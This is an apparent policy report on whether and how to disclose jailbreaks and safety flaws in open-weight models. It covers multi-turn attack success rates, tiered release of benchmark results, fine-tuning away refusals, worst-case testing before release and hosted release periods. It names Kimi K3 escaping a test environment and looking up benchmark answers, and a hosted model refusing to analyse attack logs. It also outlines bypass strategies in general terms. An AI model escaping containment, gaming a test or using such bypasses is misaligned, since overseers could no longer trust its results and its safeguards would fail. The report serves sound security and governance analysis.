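The team first sent each model 1,024 separate prompts, chosen at random from Cisco's private database. It then tested longer conversations, in which an attacking model changed its approach in response to each answer. The attacking model pursued 96 harmful aims using five general strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation, in conversations that averaged five to ten turns.

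| Model | Successful single prompts | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% |

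Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded more often than single prompts against every model, from 1.7 times as often for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. Someone choosing a model from single-prompt scores alone would have ranked Gemma below Qwen, although conversational attacks succeeded far more often against Qwen.

The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by 2025, ran the conversations and judged whether they succeeded. Cisco warns that the scores may include false positives and negatives, and that repeating the test may give different results. Gemma was also the smallest model tested, so it may have seemed to resist some attacks because it couldn't do what the attacker wanted.

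Cisco published the success rate of each strategy against each model but withheld the prompts. Without them, outsiders cannot repeat the test, and a developer cannot tell from the published figures which exchanges to train against. Neither the study nor Cisco's announcement mentions telling the eight developers beforehand.

Adopters can still act on the results. Chang and colleagues advise them to add filters that cover the whole conversation, restrict the model to its intended task and keep testing it. A Cisco executive gives similar advice in VentureBeat's *AI models block 87% of single attacks*. Cisco has a commercial interest in this advice, because it ran the tests with a security product it sells, and the study states that one purpose is to highlight the value of such products. But Cisco also distributes its own open-weight model, so it has no obvious reason to discourage all use of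 open weights.

Closed models also have this weakness. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models and found that the success rate of attacks over several turns ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the rate was almost 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on, and customers can use a result like that without waiting for a new version. Conley and Chang argue that buyers know too little about how models behave under sustained attack, and suggest that buyers either require vendors to disclose such results or commission tests themselves.

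### Openness as a way of exposing faults

Some supporters of open models argue more broadly that people find faults sooner when more of them can examine a technology. The AI educator Andrew Ng writes in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that openness "casts sunlight on technology" and ultimately makes it safer. His example is an accidental attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent during testing. A hosted model refused on safety grounds to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines. The episode is good evidence that defenders benefit from having open models, but not that they benefit from published bypasses.

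People who fear open models accept part of the argument. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a writer worried mainly about AI taking control from humans agrees that open weights speed up safety research and make society more aware of AI. Lent and colleagues add that most security specialists reject "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing about a weakness. Secrets are hard to keep, and they give users false confidence while they last.

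Disclosing a flaw helps only if someone has the capacity to respond. In October 2026, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in ordinary software led Nathan Lambert, a defender of open models, to re-examine his views. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his position but admits to being nervous about it. He notes that security teams are straining to patch the flaws. Unlike those teams, people who run a flawed open-weight model usually cannot patch what they find.

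### Whether publicity improves the next model

The main objection to publishing at once is that attackers may learn from it while developers do not. Lent and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. In their framework for AI research, Shevlane and Dafoe weigh how much publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. If old copies of a model will stay vulnerable whatever happens, much of the public benefit of releasing a method has to come from better models later.

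DeepSeek's record gives reason to doubt that this will happen reliably. In February 2025, *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported on an early public test of the company's safeguards. In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues found that a publicly known bypass of an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

An opponent of immediate publication can argue that posting the bypass gave attackers a tool that kept working beyond the model it was made for, while DeepSeek did not act on the same information. The difficulty of recalling weights does not explain that failure, because FAR.AI tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have added a filter.

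Supporters of immediate publication can reply that a developer that leaves a well-known bypass in place might also have ignored a private report. In that case, an embargo would have kept operators and buyers uninformed with no benefit. Because the old bypass was public, FAR.AI could also run it on the new model and warn people that the weakness remained.

The finding cannot settle the dispute, because it concerns one bypass and does not show how DeepSeek would have treated a private report. Other developers have responded to public pressure, as Anthropic apparently did with its cyber programme. But the DeepSeek case weakens the argument for publishing a full method in the hope of forcing a fix. It does not weaken the argument for publishing a vulnerability's existence and severity, because a company deciding whether to deploy V4-Pro can use that information even if DeepSeek never responds.

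## The case for withholding the details

A developer may ignore a published bypass while attackers keep using it. To avoid this, the person who finds a flaw can tell the public that it exists and how serious it is but withhold the method, perhaps permanently. Most security specialists distrust such secrecy. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that this distrust comes from software, where defenders have unusual advantages, and that AI researchers should not assume they have the same advantages.

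### Why AI borrowed its norms from software

In February 2019, OpenAI announced its text-generating model GPT-2 but held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. OpenAI called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics also drew on software security. Researchers at the University of Washington, who built a fake-news generator called Grover, argued that malicious actors could easily build their own, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that security through obscurity does not work. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, cited information security to justify releasing his team's model immediately and in full. One of two Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 pointed out that software embargoes often last only about a month, while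 OpenAI's delay lasted several.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these arguments often hold for software. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. New software flaws also appear constantly, and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers may well succeed without help.

In some other fields, disclosure helps defenders less than it does in ordinary software. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon. Released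 weights are more like the locks than like ordinary software, since each holder has to decide whether to replace their copy.

### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers little if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or heard it from each other. They reject researchers' frequent argument for publishing that somebody else will soon publish the same result, and advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

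Attackers must also be able to use what they read. That depends on whether they follow the research, how much of the attack it contains, and how much money and further knowledge they need to complete it. Even defensive research can help them, because a detector's design may show how to evade it.

The people who gain most from a disclosure are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on what the researcher publishes. A scientific insight mainly helps experts who had almost reached it themselves, while ready-made attack code helps people with very little skill.

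Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Three further questions determine what they gain:

- How many more people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem?
- Does an effective solution exist? A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be fundamental to the system. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop it, or the attack may overwhelm any defence.
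- How hard is it to spread the solution? The owner of a website can change it for everyone at once, but many people have to act separately to replace their locks.

The balance matters more, in either direction, when the potential harm is greater. Shevlane and Dafoe also want researchers to compare several kinds of release, from a basic result to an easy-to-use tool, rather than treat publication as all or nothing.

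Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to be worse for security in AI than in software, because people often misuse AI to exploit social habits, which are harder to change than code. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People have good reason to trust a familiar voice, and a software patch can't change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. Their framework leaves out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so a publication that harms security on balance may still be worthwhile.

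### Applying the framework to an open-weight model

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI as a tool for attackers, and flaws in the models themselves were not their subject. Their questions still apply, but the answers depend on whom the flaw harms:

| Question | Operator-facing flaw | Misuse flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Quite possibly, because they can test their own copy as often as they like | Quite possibly, and they may have other ways to get the same help |
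| Could attackers use it? | Only if they can also reach a system that runs the model | A working prompt needs little skill, though causing the harm may need much more |
| Would defenders know anyway? | Large operators might; small ones probably do not test for it | Developers might; potential victims have no reason to look |
| Who would work on a solution? | The developer, security companies and the operators themselves | Developers, hosting companies and researchers, but not a holder who wants the harmful help |
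| Does a solution exist? | Often a partial one, such as a filter or less access to sensitive files | A filter on hosted services, but nothing that binds a private holder |
| Would the solution spread? | Slowly, but each operator has a reason to adopt it | Only among holders who want it |

An operator-facing flaw has many defenders who can act on a warning, and the finder does not know most of them. Keeping the flaw's existence secret would hurt them. Withholding the method is easier to justify, at least until defenders have a filter to test.

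When a flaw allows misuse, the defenders who can use the bypass method are mostly a few developers and hosting companies, and the finder can tell them privately. Publishing the method would mainly spread it to people who want to misuse the model. It would also do little to raise the alarm, because specialists already know that people can remove the safeguards from open weights. Withholding the method mainly hurts outside researchers who could use it to design better safeguards for later models, but the finder can share it privately with some of them.

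### Releasing findings in two tiers

One way to withhold the details is to publish a summary and keep the full record for approved reviewers. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, did this in October 2026 with tests of eight open-weight models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent each model requests for harmful help, first in plain form and then altered by known bypass techniques. They published each model's overall grade and the change in its rate of safe answers. They published results for each kind of harm and each broad category of attack only as averages across all eight models.

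MLCommons withheld the prompts, the code and the identity of the specific attacks. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine these under controlled conditions, along with the models' answers and the scoring records. MLCommons gave the models' developers 14 days' notice.

Since nobody can recall published results, Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They do not expect ever to publish model-by-model results on weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons does expect to publish such results on child sexual exploitation in future, because child-safety experts advised that they would help organisations that respond to abuse. In this release, it withheld model-by-model results for every kind of harm because it could not yet calculate proper margins of error.

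MLCommons was more cautious than Cisco, which published the success rate of each attack strategy against each model. It was concerned about developers as well as attackers, because developers who knew the test prompts could train their models to pass the test without making them safer in general.

The drawback of withholding the details is that the public has to take the evidence on trust. Outside scrutiny so far has included a review of the attack code by one of MLCommons' own member organisations, which is useful but is not a fully independent audit.

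A cryptographic commitment can show that a withheld file has not changed since the finder committed to it. The finder runs the file through a function that produces a short string called a hash, and publishes only the hash. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash, but anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check that the two match. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), a study of 41 kinds of weakness in language models, divides its research materials into a public set and a restricted archive, with a commitment for the archive.

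In April 2026, Anthropic published hashes of the details of software vulnerabilities that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found and vendors had not yet patched. The company said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would reveal the details once fixes were in place.

A matching hash proves that the finder had the file when the hash appeared and has not changed it since. It does not prove that the flaw is real or serious, so someone trustworthy still has to examine the file. For Anthropic's software flaws, the patch provides a natural date for making the record public. A misuse flaw in released weights has no such date, so the public may never see the evidence.

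### What the Llama 2 researchers held back

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat models to show that it does not prevent misuse once the weights are public. They had to publish something to make that argument, and in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* they explain how they decided what to release.

The researchers considered the risks that someone might misuse the altered model or repeat their work. To limit misuse, they decided not to share the model's weights outside their research group, even privately, and took standard precautions against theft. To make the work harder to repeat, they withheld their dataset and exact methods. They published the basic idea, the cost and the results, which they thought were enough to convince readers, but acknowledged that this might still inspire others to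 try.

While Lermen and colleagues were working, other people released versions of Llama 2 that would comply with malicious requests. The team tested some of these versions and found that they refused slightly more often than its own models but still answered most harmful prompts. The team cited them as one reason to think that direct misuse of its own model was unlikely. But their availability also suggests that the team's secrecy prevented little harm, since anyone who wanted such a model could already download one.

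Their decision to withhold the details was still reasonable, because it took almost nothing away from their work. Their argument was about policy, and a policymaker can understand that removing the safeguards is cheap without seeing the training data. Withholding the details would have limited the work more if they had aimed to help engineers build safeguards that survive retraining.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

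Secrecy works only until somebody else finds the flaw. Two studies from 2017 measured how often this happens in ordinary software. Both bear on when the US government should keep a vulnerability secret for its own use and when it should tell the vendor, a decision similar to the finder's.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, obtained records of 207 exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) explains that RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the underlying vulnerabilities later became public. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

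Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used vendors' records of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a rediscovery when two separate parties reported the same flaw. The two approaches gave very different results:

| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as rediscovery | A flaw in the private collection becomes public | A second party reports a flaw that the vendor already knows about |
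| Within 90 days | 0.87% | About 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android |
| Within a year | 5.7% | 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android |
| Over the longest period measured | 40% in 14 years | Not comparable, because counting largely stops when a patch appears |

The rediscovery rate was 12.7% across the four products that Herr and colleagues studied. It was 14.0% for the Firefox browser and 3.5% for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, but the OpenSSL figure is based on only two rediscoveries among 57 flaws.

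Much of the gap comes from the kinds of flaw in each sample. RAND's flaws came from specialists who chose them for use in attacks, and these may be harder to find than the flaws people ordinarily report to vendors. At Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, participants rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one level down, which also suggests that the type of flaw matters.

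RAND's sample was also small. Herr and colleagues point out that it had accurate dates for only 61% of the exploits, or about 127. Their own figures depend heavily on how they cleaned the records. *The Hill* reported an estimate of 15% to 20% from the first version of their Harvard study. They then removed repeat reports by the same person and duplicates that Google's automated testing had generated, which lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox.

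Both methods miss people who find a flaw and keep quiet. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) defines the rediscovery rate as the share of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose, which leaves out criminals who use a flaw without disclosing it. Herr and colleagues also miss later finders, who have little reason to report a flaw once it is patched, and they think their figures are probably too low.

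How long a secret must last matters as much as the annual rate. In a conference presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon (2017) noted that changing the interval can change the estimate significantly. A software vendor needs secrecy only until users install the patch. With an open-weight model, the secret must last as long as the old model gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, which may be only a year or two if better models appear quickly. RAND's figures suggest that most secrets would last that long, but about a fifth of the Android flaws would have come out within three months.

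Both studies predate AI systems that search for flaws, and rediscovery is probably more common now. Herr and colleagues observed that many rediscoveries came from people using similar or identical tools. Anthropic says that AI has since sharply reduced the cost and skill needed to find vulnerabilities, and Mythos Preview found one that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the model also turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model produced two. Teams that point similar models at the same code are likely to find many of the same flaws.

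Secrets can also be stolen. Clary notes that RAND's figures do not account for theft, although the Shadow Brokers had recently leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Criminals later used one of the leaked vulnerabilities in the WannaCry worm. A restricted archive of working bypasses could also be stolen, so finders who use one should keep it small and limit who can open it.

### Why bypasses differ from software flaws

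The rate at which people rediscover software vulnerabilities may be a poor guide for bypasses, because an attacker can use any bypass that works, not just the one the finder has. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that simple public techniques can yield large numbers of universal bypasses for some leading models. Two people might therefore rarely find the same one, and a finder's bypass could stay secret for years while attackers used different ones to get the same help.

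The evidence is less discouraging for models with stronger safeguards. Even the most advanced models have universal bypasses, and someone recently used one to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. But FAR.AI's cost estimates suggest that finding another for that model would be expensive. Keeping a bypass secret is more useful when a replacement would cost thousands of dollars and take specialist skill than when an amateur could assemble one from public parts.

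GPT-5.6 Sol is a hosted model. Someone with an open-weight model can also change the model itself, so it is harder to argue that keeping one bypass secret will help.

### Whether one more secret protects anyone

Critics of withholding can argue that keeping a bypass secret barely inconveniences attackers. Anyone with the weights and some skill can already remove the safeguards cheaply, and people without the skill can download copies that others have altered. These critics can add that secrecy deprives defenders of information they could use to test filters and improve later models.

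In partial reply, Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication only by what the most capable wrongdoers could do without it. Many people who could paste a published prompt into a chatbot could not retrain a model, might not know that altered copies exist, or might not have a computer able to run one. Even a small obstacle may put off someone acting on impulse, though it is unlikely to stop an organised group.

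The MLCommons results give this reply some support, because known bypasses did not work equally well on every model. Across the eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% with bypasses. In the three smaller models, with up to 31 billion weights, the share rose by an average of about 21 percentage points. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers with bypasses than without them.

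Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the drop. The larger models may resist attacks better, they may recognise and refuse anything that looks like a bypass, or the automated judge may have made mistakes. The models may also have failed to understand the altered requests. If so, disguising a request enough to get it past the safeguards can also make it harder to answer. In that case, a new method that reliably got useful answers from a large model would give attackers something that the known methods do not.

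These results probably understate what a persistent attacker could do. MLCommons tested only single prompts and made no changes to the weights. Its automated judge also made more errors than MLCommons had aimed for. In Cisco's tests, attacks over several turns worked better than single prompts. Retraining a model can also remove its safeguards without the loss of quality, so that loss matters less to an attacker who can retrain.

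The case for withholding the details of a vulnerability is weak for a small open-weight model that people have already altered and shared. It is stronger for a large, recently released model, because few people can retrain it and altered copies may not yet exist. It is also stronger when a bypass works on hosted models, because attackers cannot retrain those. But the developers of hosted models can block the bypass, so the finder may need to keep it secret only until they do.

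Cryptocurrency developers have sometimes kept a flaw secret while they fixed it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot quietly fix other people's copies. A finder who withholds a misuse flaw is waiting for the old model to become obsolete. Once other tools freely offer the same help, the bypass no longer adds much danger on that model, and the finder could reconsider publishing the method. The finder should first test it on newer models, because if it still works on them, publishing it could give attackers much more capable help.

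## The case for finding the flaws before release

A developer controls every copy of a model until it publishes the weights. If someone reports a flaw before then, the developer can retrain the model, remove dangerous material from its training data or decide to keep the weights private. After publication, someone who finds a flaw can only choose between ways of limiting the damage. Supporters of a fourth view therefore want money and expertise to go into finding flaws before release.

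The argument for finding flaws before release is strongest for misuse flaws, because people who want harmful help don't yet have a copy of the model that they can keep. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point when he postponed the company's open-weight model in July 2025, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025).

### Why better refusals are not enough

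A developer can make a hosted service safer by finding bypasses before release and training the model to resist them, but anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI built TamperBench, which runs a standard set of such attacks, and used it on 21 leading open-weight models. They removed the safeguards from all 21, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

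More recent safeguards have also failed. On 9 November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that they could bypass the safeguards of Moonshot AI's newest open-weight model in every threat area they tested.

Some developers try to train models so that their refusals survive retraining. The UK AI Security Institute says attackers can defeat the current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

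These results do not show how dangerous the models are, because a model that never refuses may still give useless advice about a chemical weapon. Before release, a developer therefore mainly needs to know what its model could do for someone who has removed the refusals.

### Testing the model as an attacker would use it

The UK institute considers full-access audits one of the two most important safety measures for open-weight models. Auditors get the model's weights, so they can retrain it as a hostile user might. Testers who can only prompt a hosted version can find bypasses and observe how the unaltered model behaves, but they cannot measure what it could do after someone alters it.

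In a worst-case test, testers act as attackers by removing the model's refusals and trying to improve its dangerous skills, then measure what it can do. A finding that the model is dangerous is more conclusive than a finding that it is safe, because a later attacker may be more skilled than the testers.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company retrained both models to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than open-weight models already available. Thinking Machines also gave four outside organisations early access. Among them, FAR.AI checked whether the models would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

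### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025. Sam Altman attributed the first delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). He announced the second a week before the new launch date, saying OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. His colleague Aidan Clark added, "This one can't be deprecated," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned, and opened a $500,000 contest for outsiders to find remaining flaws.

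The tests were meant to show whether an attacker could raise the larger model to what OpenAI calls High capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Filters and account bans can reduce the risks of a hosted model but not of downloaded weights, so a High result would have been a strong reason to keep the weights private.

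In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests they ran at OpenAI. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker using OpenAI's best training methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to do better at biology with the help of a web browser, and another to do better at hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

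They compared the results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four more tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. The model had not refused the hacking tasks before retraining, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. It could not break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws on their own machine might be able to tolerate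 that many failures, but they would expose an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the retrained version. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the existing models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

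OpenAI had also asked outsiders to check its method. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it adopted nine. For example, it added training data on flawed laboratory protocols, the area where its models were furthest behind experts. The review was useful but fell well short of a full-access audit. OpenAI gave the reviewers a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a similar experiment on a hosted model. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

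METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High capability, and it had urged OpenAI to publish clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss scored but not how close it came to the level that would have counted against release. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and when it wrote about this issue, OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper.

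Even so, the tests make it easier to judge bypasses that people find later. OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove gpt-oss's refusals when it decided to release the model, so a new bypass should give them little that OpenAI had not already allowed for. Someone who finds a bypass can therefore discuss it more openly than they could if the developer had relied on refusals for safety. The exception is a technique that gets more dangerous help from gpt-oss than the retrained versions gave, because that would undermine OpenAI's reason for releasing the model.

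Wallace and colleagues also had to decide how much of their own work to disclose. They described in general terms how they trained the models and did not release the altered versions.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

The UK institute's other top-ranked measure is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes less of it. In an experiment by the institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this filtering was more than ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences added after training. It did not make the model significantly worse at other tasks.

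OpenAI had less success with a milder version. It removed some hazardous biological material from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. One likely reason is that a model can learn the same facts from the remaining half.

Thinking Machines suspects that removing dangerous knowledge works better for some subjects than others. In biology, much of that knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and may struggle to work out for itself. The company calls this an open question, since a capable enough model might work out what the developer left out. Hacking looks harder because it relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to have.

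Attackers can also train a model on the material its developer removed from the training data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had removed might have made it more dangerous than their tests showed. An attacker would have to find those documents first, which is easier for published research than for unpublished laboratory know-how.

### How Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability

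Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried removal on a much more capable model in October 2026. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training, when the model learned by trial and error (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company did not want to publish the weights of a model that was better at hacking than any existing one, open or closed.

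Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar build that it had trained without removing anything. Its test, which it has not published, used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to turn each vulnerability into an attack that could run any code on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores for two other models as well:

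| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, build without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and a model that succeeds four times out of five is still a powerful tool for an attacker. The comparison also does not show how much of the lost ability someone could restore by retraining the model on hacking material.

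Few developers publish a comparison like this, and Maier suggests asking others to do the same. Outsiders can run their own tests on the released weights, but they cannot repeat the comparison because they have neither Moonshot's test nor the build without the removal. They have to rely on Moonshot's report of the size of the effect.

### Using a hosted period for coordinated disclosure

A developer can also offer a model through its own servers before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines proposes doing this in stages. Selected defenders get early access to find and patch weaknesses in their own systems, and vetted researchers may retrain the model on the company's servers or study its internals. The public then gets monitored access, and the company publishes the weights only if the evidence from earlier stages supports it. Thinking Machines likens the defenders' head start to the private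 warning that software vendors get before a flaw becomes public.

During a hosted period, ordinary coordinated disclosure would work for flaws in the model itself. On launch day, the developer would open a reporting channel and name the earliest date for releasing the weights. If someone privately reported a bypass, the developer could block it on its servers, which would protect everyone because nobody else would be running the model. The developer would then retrain the model and ask the finder to check the new version. The finder could publish once the corrected version was in place, and if it wasn't ready by the planned release date, the developer would postpone releasing the weights. Companies that planned to run the model themselves would start with a version in which the developer had already fixed the operator-facing flaws reported so far.

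The developer might block the bypass on its servers and stop there, leaving the weights unchanged. The vulnerability report should therefore stay open until the developer has corrected the weights or publicly explained why it cannot.

Moonshot's hosted periods have been short for finding and fixing flaws before the weights are released. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the model was available through its apps and programming interface and that the full weights would follow by 4 November, 12 days after the 23 October launch. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on Hugging Face by 5 November. The FAR.AI researchers published their findings four days later. Anthropic took 19 days to restore access to Fable 5 with a new filter, and changing a model's weights and retesting it could easily take longer.

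Kimi K3 was hosted for 11 days, from 16 to 27 July, before Moonshot released its weights. During that time, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of the network attack, though the network had no active defenders. Moonshot still released the weights on schedule four days after the report (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

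The results were not an overwhelming argument for delaying release. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. But Moonshot's hosting setup had limited the institutes to some of their tests, and UK AISI planned to run its standard set only after the weights were public. A period of hosted access before release would be more useful if trusted testers could examine the weights confidentially while the developer could still change its plans.

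The developer also has to be willing to delay the release. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, and the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Thinking Machines says its stages need not end with a release. Announcing a firm release date at launch makes it harder for a developer to act on what testers find.

Even a longer hosted period would not reveal every flaw. A malicious finder has good reason to keep a bypass secret until the weights are out, because the developer can no longer block it after that. Waiting longer also delays people who want to use the model to defend their own systems. Thinking Machines warns that the stages must move quickly enough that what defenders learn stays relevant.

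### What testing before release can miss

Testers have weeks or months with a model, while people who download it can study it for years. Some problems are found soon after release. In August 2026, when Kimi K3's weights were already public, the model drew scrutiny for escaping from a test environment and looking up a benchmark's answers online. Other problems may take much longer to find, as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD did.

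Techniques also improve, so someone may later get more out of a model than its testers could. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss fairly simple tools, and they cite research in which models did better by delegating parts of a task to other models. OpenAI had already found that giving its models a web browser substantially raised their scores on tests of biological risk. A model that was harmless when its developer tested it might become dangerous, without any change to its weights, once someone connects it to specialised hacking software or to another model with the skills it lacks.

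Developers who mean no harm can also create the danger. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains an open-weight model for its own research and then publishes the result. The start-up might unintentionally make the model much better at dangerous biology, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did not cover that possibility.

A developer can allow for some of this by releasing weights only when the model scores well below the danger level. The margin needed depends on how fast techniques improve, which nobody can measure in advance. OpenAI has not published its threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how much margin gpt-oss had.

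OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Moonshot all justified their releases partly by pointing to other models that were at least as capable. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since an attacker gains little from a model no better than one they already have. But each release raises the baseline for the next, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any one release seeming to matter. They recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well. In 2025, they thought even small open-weight models might eventually reach High capability.

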